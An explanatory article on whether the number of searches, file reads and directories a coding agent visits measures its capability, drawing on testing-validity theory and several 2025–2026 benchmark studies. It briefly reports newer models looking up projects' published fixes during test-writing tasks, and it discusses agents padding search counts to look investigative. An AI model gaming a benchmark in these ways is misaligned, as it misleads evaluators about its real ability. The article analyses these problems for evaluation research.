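# Search Counts and Directories Visited as Measures of Coding Agent Capability

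## What is counted when a coding agent searches a codebase

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task in steps, using tools to search code, read and edit files, and run tests. Claude Code and Codex are two well-known examples. Each step leaves an entry in a log, so anyone with the log can count how often the agent searched, how many files it opened and how many folders it looked into. Researchers and companies that test agents publish these counts alongside the share of tasks solved. They disagree about what a high count means, partly because two teams can get different numbers from the same log.

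### Repositories, harnesses and trajectories

A coding agent works in a repository, which contains a project's folders and files and the history of changes to them. A large project has thousands of files, and a bug may come from a single line in one of them. The agent usually starts a run with little more than a description of the problem, so it has to issue commands and read their output to learn what is in the repository.

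The software that carries out those commands is the harness (many papers call it a scaffold). It gives the model its tools and instructions and sets limits such as a maximum number of steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, points out that a test of "an agent" is a test of the harness and the model working together. A search count is likewise a result of both.

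A trajectory is the ordered log of one run. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) defines it as a sequence of triples, each with a thought (what the model wrote about its reasoning), an action (a command or other tool call) and the result of that action. Log formats used in practice are similar. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* documents one that several harnesses can produce, in which each agent step holds a message, a list of tool calls, their output and token counts. A step can include several tool calls, so a run of ten steps may contain fifteen tool calls. A process metric is any number computed from the trajectory rather than from the final result.

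The final result is measured separately by the pass rate, the share of runs that pass (also called "resolve rate" or "Pass@1"). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them, which for coding tasks usually means running tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, an agent's change passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that worked before. Most benchmarks also keep a reference solution for each task, a known correct change or answer. Anthropic recommends writing one because it proves that the task is solvable and that the grading works. An evaluator can also use it to check whether the agent's searches ever reached the files that a correct fix changed.

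### An invented run

Suppose the repository belongs to a small online shop, and the reported bug is that the checkout rejects lowercase discount codes. The agent works through a shell, a computer's text command line. In the table below, `ls` lists a folder's contents, `cd` moves into a folder, `grep -rn` searches every file under a folder for a piece of text, `cat` prints a file, `sed -i` edits one, and `pytest` runs tests. `&&` chains several commands into one call. Every call starts again from the top folder.

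| Step | Action | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ls` | The contents of the top folder |
| 2 | `cd shop && ls && grep -rn "discount" .` | The contents of `shop`, then matching lines from seven files |
| 3 | `cat shop/cart/discounts.py` | The file |
| 4 | `search_code "clean_code"` | An error: no such tool exists |
| 5 | `grep -rn "clean_code" shop` | Matching lines from two files |
| 6 | `cat shop/utils/text.py && cat shop/api/checkout.py` | Both files |
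| 7 | `ls tests && cat tests/test_discounts.py` | The contents of `tests`, then the file |
| 8 | `sed -i` on `shop/cart/discounts.py` | One changed line |
| 9 | `pytest tests/test_discounts.py` | The discount tests pass |
| 10 | `pytest` | All tests pass |

One simple way to count is to treat each call as one action and label it by its main purpose, which gives ten actions. The search count is two, because steps 2 and 5 searched for text. Step 4 is left out because it tried to search but searched nothing. The agent read four files (`discounts.py`, `text.py`, `checkout.py` and `test_discounts.py`). It visited six directories, meaning that it listed, searched or read something in each of them (the top directory, `shop`, `shop/cart`, `shop/utils`, `shop/api` and `tests`). The exploration share is the percentage of actions spent listing, searching or reading. Steps 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 did this,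 so the share is six out of ten, or 60%.

### The same run under other rules

Each of these numbers depends on how commands are split and grouped. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI benchmark that covers answering questions about code, writing tests and restructuring code, splits every chained call into its single commands before counting. Its "Searches" group includes `grep` and `find`, as well as the commands for moving around and looking at folders, `ls`, `cd`, `pwd` and `tree`. Printing a file with `cat` counts as a file operation, along with creating, copying and deleting files.

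Under that rule, step 2 contains three searches and steps 1, 5 and 7 contain one each, for a total of six. The ten calls become thirteen commands, excluding the failed call in step 4, which fits none of the groups. If the four `cat` commands are counted with the six searches, exploration makes up ten of the thirteen commands, or 77%.

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) instead gives each tool call in its large collection of SWE-rebench runs one primary label out of ten, with separate labels for listing a folder, searching for text and reading a file. If step 2 is labelled by its `grep` and step 7 by its `cat`, the run has one listing, two searches and three reads. Four of the six searches in the other count are no longer counted as searches, because one is now a listing and three are inside calls labelled by a different command.

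Their two main numbers are also based on different sets of actions. The action total includes every attempted call, even a malformed or rejected one, but excludes the final submission. The exploration share includes only operations that the harness carried out and the parser could recognise as work on the repository. Step 4 therefore counts towards the total of ten but not towards the share, which is six out of nine.

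| Measure | Plain count | Raghavendra and colleagues | Badertdinov and Golubev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total actions | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Search count | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Exploration share | 60% | 77% | 67% |

Papers also define "exploration" differently. Bouzenia and Pradel sort actions into eight categories, in which "Explore" covers listing, navigating and reading, while "Search" is a separate category. By their definition, the invented run has four Explore actions. By Badertdinov and Golubev's definitions, it has six actions that count toward the exploration share, but only one whose primary label is "exploration". A reader comparing figures from two papers has to check these definitions first.

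The number of files accessed also depends on the definition. *RepoMirage* (2026), a benchmark that disguises the structure of repositories to test whether agents can still navigate them, counts a file as accessed once the agent has seen any of its contents. A search that prints matching lines therefore counts, but a listing that shows only the file's name does not. The first `grep` in the invented run printed lines from seven files, two of which the agent later opened in full. Adding `text.py` and `test_discounts.py` brings the total to nine accessed files, compared with four if only opened files count. File names can still help predict what an agent does next, even when they don't count as accesses. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied 499 runs in which an agent had to find the files relevant to an issue, and found that the paths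 the agent had just seen in tool output were the strongest predictor of its next action.

The number of directories visited also depends on the counting rule, because a `grep` over `shop` passes through every folder inside it. The plain count above included only the folder where the search began. If `shop` has nine subfolders and all of them count, the total rises from six to twelve for the same agent actions.

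### Length, cost and the size of a command

Some studies measure the whole run, which avoids having to define a search. Bouzenia and Pradel define trajectory length as the number of iterations, each made up of a thought, an action and a result. They define trajectory cost as the total number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads in prompts and writes in thoughts and actions over the run. The invented run has a length of ten, and its cost depends on how much text each command returned.

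The number of tokens a model reads can grow faster than the number of steps in a run, because many harnesses send the whole log so far back to the model at every step. Suppose the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. The model reads 65,000 prompt tokens over ten steps and 230,000 over twenty, about three and a half times as many. A search late in a long run therefore makes the model read a longer prompt than the same search at the start, but a search count treats the two as equal.

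A count also leaves out how much text each command returns. Badertdinov and Golubev describe a task from a music library, ytmusicapi, that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved in all five of their runs with the same harness. Opus 5 averaged 67.2 actions, including 25.4 for exploration and reading, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 11.6, including 4.6. In the example commands, Opus 5 cut its search output off after 20 lines, while GPT-5.6 Sol printed up to 800 lines of a file at once. So although Opus 5 took more than five times as many exploration and reading actions, it may not have read five times as much code. This is one task, picked to illustrate the contrast, but in general many narrow commands can return about as much text as a few wide ones.

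### How accurate the labels are

Thousands of runs contain too many actions to label by hand, so Badertdinov and Golubev use a parser, a program that labels them by matching patterns in the commands. The parser has to recognise the same action in many forms. Opus 4.7, for example, uses a dedicated reading tool for 90.5% of its file reads in Claude Code, but uses such a tool for only 5.5% in a generic shell harness. A parser that matched only `cat` would miss almost all the file reads in Claude Code.

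To check the parser, they drew 500 actions from runs not used to develop it and had six language models label each action without seeing the parser's output. A label became the reference when at least five of the six models chose it. The parser matched the reference on 82.4% of primary operations and on 77.0% of target file roles, such as test file or ordinary code. They advise treating metrics that depend strongly on file paths as rough proxies. Directories visited also depends on paths, so the same caution should apply.

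The 82.4% match rate is an imperfect guide to how many labels are correct in an ordinary run. The sample deliberately included many rare and ambiguous commands, which a pattern-matcher labels less accurately than a simple `ls`, so the rate on everyday actions may well be higher. But the reference labels come from six models, not people, and the models may share the same mistakes. The check also covers only single actions, so it can't detect actions the parser missed.

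Labelling by hand also leaves some actions uncategorized. Bouzenia and Pradel studied 120 trajectories with 2,822 iterations. They assigned the known tools to categories automatically and inspected the remaining actions themselves, but 8.3% of the actions fitted none of their eight categories, and they excluded these from the later analysis.

### Searches that the main log does not show

Many harnesses let an agent delegate work, often searching, to a sub-agent with its own instructions and log. Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code describes a built-in sub-agent called Explore, which can read and search but not edit. Explore works in a separate context and returns only a summary, so that search results do not fill up the main conversation. The main transcript shows the delegation as a single tool call. Claude Code stores the sub-agent's transcript in a separate file, which it deletes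 after 30 days by default. Sub-agents can start further sub-agents, up to three layers below the main conversation.

If the agent in the invented run had delegated steps 2 to 7, the main log would contain one listing, one delegation, one edit and two test runs. The counts of searches and files read would both be zero, even though the fix would be the same and the work much the same.

Agents vary a great deal in how often they start sub-agents. On the questions about code in Raghavendra and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code started at least one sub-agent in 96.5% of its runs and averaged 2.64 per run. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a comparable tool in Gemini CLI, Google's harness, but used it in 1.1% of its runs. Comparing the two by their main logs alone would leave out part of Claude's searching in nearly every run and almost none of Gemini's.

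Whether the missing searches can be recovered depends on the log format. NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)* describes an exporter that embeds the logs of nested agents in the parent file, where a counting program can find them if it is written to look there. A call to a sub-agent can also be logged under an ordinary tool name. In *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), a study of how tools shape agents' behaviour, the tool for searching in plain English is a sub-agent that runs on the same model as the main agent, so one logged call to it may represent several searches.

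### Two readings of a high count

Even after an evaluator has set a counting rule and found all the logs, the count still needs to be interpreted. One interpretation is that an agent with a high count is thorough and checks how the code fits together before changing anything. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* puts this most plainly: "stronger agents are more investigative". Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, the public leaderboard for the part of the benchmark made up of questions about code, mentions aggressive searching as a habit of one leading model. In July 2026, Scale Labs raised the step limit in one harness from 250 to 500 for newer models, to let them explore more.

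A high count can instead be read as a sign of inefficiency, where the agent cannot find what it needs or keeps looking after it has found it. Bouzenia and Pradel describe failed runs in which the agent goes through repetitive cycles. In *CrossSWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span more than one repository, some models found the relevant code early and others spent more steps exploring, but the longer runs did not consistently do better. *RepoMirage* uses the term "exploration drift" for agents that open more files but move on to editing less often.

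The invented run is consistent with either thoroughness or inefficiency. The agent opened four files and changed one. On the thoroughness reading, it opened the other three to check that the fix would not break the checkout or the tests. Someone who sees inefficiency would point out that the agent had the right file on screen at step 3 and took five more steps to change a line in it.

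## What would make a search count a valid measure of capability

Whether a high search count indicates a capable agent is a question of validity. The term comes from educational and psychological testing, where specialists have long argued over when a number summarising behaviour supports a conclusion about ability.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they base on it. He used "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour, including behaviour outside formal tests, so the definition also applies to a search count taken from an agent's log. Whether the count is valid depends on what it is meant to measure. To measure how many search commands an agent ran, it needs little more than a clear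 counting rule and a complete log. Scale AI's statement that stronger agents are more investigative links the count to something much broader, the general ability to complete coding tasks.

In testing theory, a construct is an attribute that nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should broadly agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores for other abilities (discriminant validity). A search count that measured coding capability should therefore rise and fall with other measures of coding capability, and depend much less on things like how many lines of output the harness lets through.

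Messick names two ways a measure can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, as a search count does because it doesn't measure whether the agent's edit was correct. It can also pick up something irrelevant, as when a test of subject knowledge uses such difficult wording that poor readers fail it. Similarly, a harness that cuts off search results after 20 lines can raise the search count by forcing an agent to search again for text that another harness would have shown the first time.

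Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as checking each step of an argument. Messick describes an earlier example in which Kane identified seven assumptions behind using a test to place students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Inferring capability from search counts also depends on several assumptions. The counting program has to recognise searches correctly, differences in the count have to come from the agents rather than their tasks or settings, and extra searches have to reflect thoroughness rather than poor targeting. The pattern also has to hold on tasks the evaluator has not tried. Strong evidence for one of these assumptions doesn't make up for the failure of another.

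The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional bodies according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page, list five sources of validity evidence for tests. One is response processes, meaning how people reach their answers. *Validity evidence based on response processes* (Padilla and Benítez, 2014) reviews the methods for collecting this evidence. For example, researchers might check whether people taking a test of mathematical reasoning reason about the problems or just apply a memorised procedure. The process data then help to interpret a separate score, the number of correct answers. An agent's log can also help to interpret its score by showing whether the agent ever looked at the code it fixed. Using the number of searches as a score for capability goes further and needs its own evidence. Zumbo, Maddox and Care find no consensus among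 assessment researchers on what response process data are.

AI benchmarks often lack validity evidence even for their main scores. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of 46 papers coded twice. The paper recommends controlling for unrelated demands that affect the result and checking the accuracy of any program that extracts the data, and both recommendations apply directly to search counts.

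### Why more searching can mean better or worse

Some researchers who use process metrics accept both readings of a high count. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training software agents, adds that a short run is ambiguous too, since the agent may have been efficient or stopped too early. By contrast, *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) represents each run as a graph and interprets a wider spread of code regions as a sign that the agent had difficulty settling on the right ones.

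A simple model shows why neither a higher nor a lower search count indicates greater capability in general. In this model, a task requires an agent to find *k* files, and each search finds one new required file with probability *p* and otherwise finds none. An agent that continues until it has every file needs *k*/*p* searches on average. More accurate searching raises *p* and so lowers the count, but the count also depends on when the agent stops. Three invented agents on a task with four required files illustrate this.

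| Agent | Searches that find a required file | When it stops | Average searches | Average required files found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | When it has all four | 5 | 4 |
| B | 40% | When it has all four | 10 | 4 |
| C | 40% | After two searches | 2 | 0.8 |

Agent A is the best of the three because it finds everything with half as many searches as B, but its search count falls between those of B and C. Ranking the agents by search count therefore never puts A first, whether the ranking favors more searches or fewer. An evaluator who tested only A and B would conclude that better agents search less, while one who tested only B and C would conclude that they search more.

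Capability can also add searches after the agent has found what it needs, because a careful agent may look for other code that uses the function it is about to change. Suppose agent A makes three such checks on every task and B makes none. On a task with one required file, A now averages 4.25 searches and B 2.5. With four required files, A averages 8 and B still averages 10. A searches more than B on the smaller task and less on the larger one because it needs fewer searches to find each file, while its number of checks stays the same.

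Task size also affects the count. Without the extra checks, A needs ten searches to find eight files, the same number B needs to find four. Pooling runs from different tasks can therefore make an agent's failed runs look longer than its successful ones, even if longer runs succeed more often on each task.

In real searches, one command can reveal several files, and the last required file may be much harder to find than the first. These complications would change the exact numbers, but greater capability could still raise or lower the search count, as long as it affects both how accurately an agent searches and how long it continues. Separating these two effects requires comparing the code the agent found with the code the task required, as search recall and precision do.

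### Settings and habits also change the count

Reasoning effort is a setting that makes the same model think and act more or less before it finishes. On a fixed set of 110 tasks, Badertdinov and Golubev found that GPT-5.5 averaged 24.2 actions at medium effort and 43.4 at extra-high effort in the same generic harness. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 33.2 in that harness at high effort, so GPT-5.5 took fewer actions than Opus 4.8 at one setting and more at the other. The harness also affects the count. Opus 4.8 at high effort averaged 39.8 actions in Claude Code, a fifth more than in the generic harness.

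These figures include edits and tests, but exploration accounts for much of the change. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised Opus 4.8 from low to extra-high effort in Claude Code, the average run grew by 23.1 actions, 12.7 of them exploration or reading.

Agents that succeed equally often can also work in different ways, including how they search. The same researchers compared 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness and had pass rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed detectably in total actions, exploration share or the number of test runs. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this, because 96.7% of the pairs differed on at least three of a wider set of six measures, compared with 0.78% of random splits of a single agent's runs into halves. However, the agents in a pair may have solved different tasks, and because the pairs were chosen for equal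 pass rates, the comparison can't test whether the search count rises with capability.

Some of that variation seems to come from stable habits. Badertdinov and Golubev described each of 111 agent configurations by eight features of its behaviour, including exploration share but excluding success and total actions. When they used these features to identify each configuration from its runs on a different set of repositories, the closest match was correct 85.1% of the time, against 0.9% by chance. Differences in the tasks attempted may have made the configurations easier to identify. But even a perfectly consistent measure can reflect a style of working and be a poor guide to ability.

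### A parallel from human testing

The time people spend on a test question is similarly ambiguous, since a slow answer may come from careful work or from a lack of fluency. In *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) investigated when each explanation applies. They used data from 1,020 adults in Germany who took part in a 2010 trial of an international survey of adult skills. The analysis covered 49 reading tasks and 18 problem-solving tasks, all done on a computer with no overall time limit. In the problem-solving tasks, people used simulated websites and software to find and handle information.

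The statistical model predicted the log-odds of a correct answer from the person's skill, the easiness of the task and the logarithm of the time spent on it. A positive time effect means that, at a given skill and easiness, longer times went with a higher chance of a correct answer. This effect could vary between tasks and between people. The first row below gives the effect for a task of average difficulty, and the other two give estimates for selected combinations of person and task.

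| Situation | Reading | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Task of average difficulty | −0.61 | +0.56 |
| Skilled person, easy task | −1.90 | −0.62 |
| Less skilled person, hard task | +0.55 | +1.69 |

Longer times were associated with wrong answers in reading and with correct answers in problem solving, but both patterns reversed at the extremes. Goldhammer and colleagues attribute this to the difference between routine and deliberate thinking. Skilled people can do easy tasks almost automatically, so a long time suggests that something has gone wrong, whereas hard tasks need deliberate steps that take time.

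One problem-solving task, "Job Search", most resembles an agent's search through a repository. People started from a page of search results linking to five websites and had to bookmark the two that required neither registration nor a fee. Among the 182 people in this analysis, total time had no clear relationship with success. Goldhammer and colleagues then divided the time by page. People who spent more time on the two relevant websites were more likely to succeed (+0.96), while those who spent more time on the results page, which gave no hint about which sites qualified, were more likely to fail (−1.78). Time on the three irrelevant sites had no clear relationship with the result. Total time combined two opposite effects, and a search count can do the same when it adds useful searches to aimless ones.

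The study did not control how long people worked, so it cannot show that extra time caused better answers. The researchers point out that motivation could lead people both to take longer and to think harder. Their page-by-page analysis also covers only one task. Time is also different from a number of searches, and an explanation based on human routines may not apply to language models. The study cannot predict whether agents that search more will succeed more often. It does show that, within one survey, whether more time went with better or worse answers depended on both the task and the person.

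Goldhammer and colleagues also separate differences within a person from differences between people. Someone who rushes a task tends to make more mistakes, yet the fastest people in a group may still be the most accurate. Similarly, giving one model more reasoning effort might help it even if the best models search less than weaker ones. An experiment on one model therefore can't show how to rank different models by their search counts.

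### Four tests for the evidence

Search counts are a valid measure of capability only if they track it when agents face equally difficult tasks. The most direct test is to compare different agents' runs on the same task and check whether those that search more succeed more often. A statistical model that accounts for task difficulty can serve a similar purpose. The direction of the relationship may differ between easy and hard tasks, but the theory should then predict where it changes. *Validating test score interpretations using time information* (Engelhardt and Goldhammer, 2019) specified in advance which underlying skill should influence the link between speed and ability in human reading and in reasoning, and found that only the expected skill did in each. An explanation added after seeing the results would be much weaker, since "thorough" or "inefficient" can describe almost any high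 count.

If search counts measure model capability, they should also rank models similarly across harnesses, though absolute counts may change when tools return more text or combine several commands. The comparison has to hold reasoning effort and step limits constant, or at least report them. If the ranking changes, the count may still describe a particular combination of model and harness, which is useful to someone choosing between finished products, but it would not support a general claim about the model.

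A count also needs to add predictive value beyond what the evaluator already knows. Suppose the evaluator has an agent's pass rate on 200 tasks and wants to predict its success on 100 new ones of known difficulty. Adding the agent's average search count from the first 200 should make the prediction more accurate. Counts from the new runs would be less convincing evidence, because an agent may keep searching as a result of already failing. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) uses six process metrics, including the number of steps and the rate of failed tool calls, alongside task results to test agents more efficiently. According to the paper, the meaning of a step count depends on the task outcome and the other process metrics. An improvement from all six together would not show whether a raw count helps by itself.

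Finally, agents and their developers should not be able to improve the count without improving the work. Messick treats the consequences of using a score as part of validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), objects that this combines two separate questions, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. Gaming matters for both, because once developers train agents to produce a high count, the count stops reflecting the behaviour it was meant to measure. An agent could run ten pointless `grep` commands after fixing the discount bug and appear more investigative with the same one-line change. Training can shift the count. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, an agent trained with rewards for its behaviour made fewer searches and ran more tests. Rewarding low counts is also risky, because the easiest way to get one is to give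 up after two searches, as agent C does.

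## Whether stronger models search more

Stronger models searched more than weaker ones in two comparisons of coding agents, though each gave detailed figures for only a few models. Larger studies found no consistent pattern, but most counted total actions, tokens or web searches rather than codebase searches.

### Scale AI's case for yes

When Scale AI completed its SWE Atlas benchmark in May 2026, it concluded that investigation "correlates directly with success". The agent answers questions about a codebase in 124 of the benchmark's 284 tasks, writes missing tests in 90, and refactors code (reorganises it without changing what the program does) in 70.

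The clearest figures come from questions about software, such as exactly what a mail server does when a delivery keeps timing out. The agent usually has to run the software to answer that one. Raghavendra and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 performed more than twice as many operations as Claude Opus 4.6 across searches, file operations and code executions. In mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is the shell, GPT-5.4 passed 36.3% of its runs and Opus 4.6 passed 30.0%. The three models that led the leaderboard at the time also had much longer runs than the others.

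However, Scale AI uses "investigation" for a different behaviour in each part of the benchmark. For the questions, it cites how often the models ran code; for test writing, how early in the run they searched and read; and for refactoring, whether they changed every file that needed changing. None of these is a search count, and an agent that misses a file in a refactoring task will often fail for that reason alone.

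Much of this investigation involves work other than searching, such as running the application. One question asked the agent to explain why replies sent through SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, sometimes reach the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started the application's database, created two contacts with the same reply address and sent four test replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent one test reply, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code. GPT-5.4 got furthest, but it failed because it never tested a reply that matched no contact.

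### Limits of the SWE Atlas comparison

The two pass rates on the questions each have a 95% confidence interval of ±4.9 points. These intervals overlap, but the difference could still be real. If the two sets of runs are independent, the 6.3-point gap has an interval from about −0.6 to 13.2. The gap is clearer over all three parts of the benchmark, at 38.0% against 31.8%, with an interval from about 1.7 to 10.7. These intervals treat three attempts at the same task as separate evidence, so they are probably too narrow. GPT-5.4 was probably the stronger model in this harness, but this is only one pair of models.

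GPT-5.4 also ran at extra-high reasoning effort and Opus 4.6 at high, so some of the extra operations may come from the setting. Opus 4.7 would make a better comparison because it also ran at extra-high effort and scored almost the same as GPT-5.4 on the questions (36.0%). But Raghavendra and colleagues' breakdown of when agents searched covers only GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The grading also favours thorough agents. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, which has more than ten items on average. If an agent had the same independent chance of satisfying each item on a ten-item checklist, it would pass 28% of the time with an 88% chance per item and 35% of the time with a 90% chance. A small gain in coverage could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The leading models also wrote answers of more than 1,200 words, and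 models with longer answers tended to pass more often. Extra searching may help less on a bug fix, where one correct change can be enough.

Sub-agents are another possible sign of investigation. Opus 4.6 used them in nearly every run on the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did. Two smaller models differed in the same way, with Sonnet 4.6 starting at least one in 98.9% of its runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 0.3%. The Claude models also scored higher than the Gemini models, but sub-agents do not seem to be the reason. Opus 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 17.3 points on the questions when each ran in its own company's harness, and by 16.5 points in mini-SWE-agent, which has no sub-agent tool. GPT-5.4, running in Codex, scored highest of all, and the version of Codex in the study had no sub-agents.

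### Test writing and outdated remarks

The results for test writing fit Scale AI's conclusion less well. Raghavendra and colleagues describe codebase search as only "weakly correlated" with the models' pass rates, and they found no clear pattern for file operations or code executions. GPT-5.4 searched heavily at the start of its runs, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so later, but this difference in timing doesn't show that GPT-5.4 searched more overall.

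Stronger models also wrote fewer tests. GPT-5.4 wrote the fewest of the models in the shared harness and had the highest leaderboard score in that harness at the time. Part of the grading is a mutation check, which removes the code under test and reruns the agent's tests to see whether they fail, as useful tests should. Models that wrote many tests had more that still passed or that tested something else. The better models on Scale AI's benchmark therefore wrote fewer tests because they wrote them more precisely, and they may search less for the same reason.

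Most of the published remarks about behaviour predate the models that now lead. The text on the questions lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 as the top three. On the current leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 is first with 63.2%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-5.4 in Codex is tenth with 40.8%. On test writing, Fable 5.1 is first with 67.0% and GPT-5.4 is eighth. The remarks do not compare how much the new leaders search.

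Two problems would complicate such a comparison. In July 2026, Scale AI changed the test-writing tasks because newer models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, had started looking up the project's own published fixes. Looking up a fix can raise both an agent's search count and its pass rate without showing that it understood the code. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused some questions that triggered their security filters, and the leaderboard scores refusals as failures. Refused runs contain little searching, so including them would make searching look more useful than it is.

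### Search counts on SWE-Bench Pro

The most direct support for the claim that stronger models search more comes from four models released in 2025. *Reference Tables*, published by the software consultancy nilenso, covers 2,920 runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks from about eleven open-source projects. Each model attempted the same 730 tasks once. The search count includes text searches, file name searches and directory listings.

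| Model | Tasks solved | Searches per run | Directory listings per run | Reads per run | All steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7% | 19.6 | 2.7 | 17.0 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5 | 36.3% | 12.9 | 3.9 | 21.2 | 59.5 |
| GLM 4.5 | 35.5% | 8.9 | 3.5 | 13.9 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.5% | 3.6 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 43.5 |

The models rank in the same order by searches as by tasks solved. Sonnet 4.5 also had the longest runs, but run length does not explain the whole pattern, because searches made up 25% of its steps and only 8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most edits of the four, about 18 per run, and seems to have started changing code after looking at relatively little of it.

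With only four models, though, a perfect match in this direction would occur by chance one time in 24. The order of the middle two is also uncertain, because GPT-5 solved only six more tasks than GLM 4.5 while making almost 50% more searches. The pattern did not hold in every project either. Sonnet 4.5 took the most steps in all eleven projects but solved the most tasks in only eight, and GPT-5 did better in the other three.

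The harness probably hindered GPT-5, whose pass rate might have been higher in one that suited it. The model repeatedly called a patching command that the harness did not have, and many of its shell commands contained stray characters. nilenso puts commands that ended in a shell error in a separate category, which includes 2,748 of GPT-5's text searches. Counting these as searches would raise GPT-5's average from 12.9 to 16.7 per run but would not change its rank.

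### Newer models that take fewer actions

The SWE-rebench corpus shows a different pattern. Badertdinov and Golubev collected 143,209 runs from 117 models. They compared successive Anthropic and OpenAI releases on a fixed set of 110 tasks, using one generic harness. The Opus models ran at high effort, and the GPT models in the table ran at medium. The comparison describes behaviour, so the table also includes each model's pass rate on the SWE Atlas questions as a rough guide to its strength.

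| Model | Average actions, SWE-rebench | Pass rate, SWE Atlas questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.8 | 40.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.2 | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.6 | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4 | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.2 | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8 | 46.0% |

The Opus models scored higher with each release. The number of actions they took fell twice and then rose again, leaving Opus 5 with almost the same number as Opus 4.6 but a pass rate 30 points higher. GPT-5.6 Sol took almost 50% fewer actions than GPT-5.4. The three GPT models' pass rates differ by no more than the margin of error, and refusals lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but there is no evidence that it is weaker than GPT-5.4.

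The two columns come from different tasks, and the pass rates come from Claude Code and Codex instead of the generic harness, mostly at higher effort. The comparison therefore can't give a precise correlation, but it makes it unlikely that the number of actions rises steadily with capability.

Actions also include edits and test runs. Multiplying total actions by the published share of file reads gives a rough number of reads per run: 15 for Opus 4.6, 12 for Opus 4.7, 9 for Opus 4.8 and 13 for Opus 5, and about 7, 6 and 4 for the GPT models. These estimates follow the same pattern as total actions. But they leave out text searches, and as the ytmusicapi example showed, an agent can make fewer reads without reading less code.

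The fall among the GPT models is partly due to doing more work in each command. GPT-5.6 Sol made 72% of its edits through short Python programs written directly into a command, compared with 55% for GPT-5.4. On a task from PyPSA, an energy-modelling project, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both succeeded in all five runs. Opus 5 averaged 62.4 actions and ran tests 12.4 times, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.0 actions and ran tests 3.4 times. On an astronomy task that both also solved every time, Opus 5 averaged 69.8 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 20.2.

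### Models with equal pass rates

In the 60 matched pairs described earlier, models with nearly equal pass rates often did not take similar numbers of actions, which suggests that the number of actions does not depend closely on capability. The median difference in pass rate within a pair was only 0.4 percentage points. The six measures of behaviour were total actions, exploration share, edits to non-test files, test runs, repeated failures and actions after the last productive step.

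Badertdinov and Golubev used a split-half control to measure how much an agent differs from itself between runs. For each agent in the pairs, they took four of its five runs on every task, divided them at random into two groups of two, and compared the groups on the same six measures. Any difference they detected was a false alarm, because both groups came from the same agent. They repeated the procedure with 100 random divisions.

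| Measures with a detectable difference | Same agent, split in half | Different agents, equal pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.8% | 96.7% |

The first row shows why the control is necessary. Each measure gives a false alarm about 6% of the time. With six independent measures, at least one would give a false alarm about 31% of the time (1 − 0.94⁶), which is close to the observed figure. A difference on a single measure is therefore weak evidence that two agents work differently.

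These results rule out a tight link between capability and behaviour, but not a loose one. Averages over at least 50 tasks with five runs each are fairly precise, so even a detectable difference may be small.

### Tokens and cost

Token totals are available for far more models than search counts are, but they are a cruder measure of searching. The SWE-rebench leaderboard for February 2026 lists 34 models and products tested on 57 problems. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, solving 65.3%, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b came last with 33.3%. Both used about 1.3 million tokens per problem.

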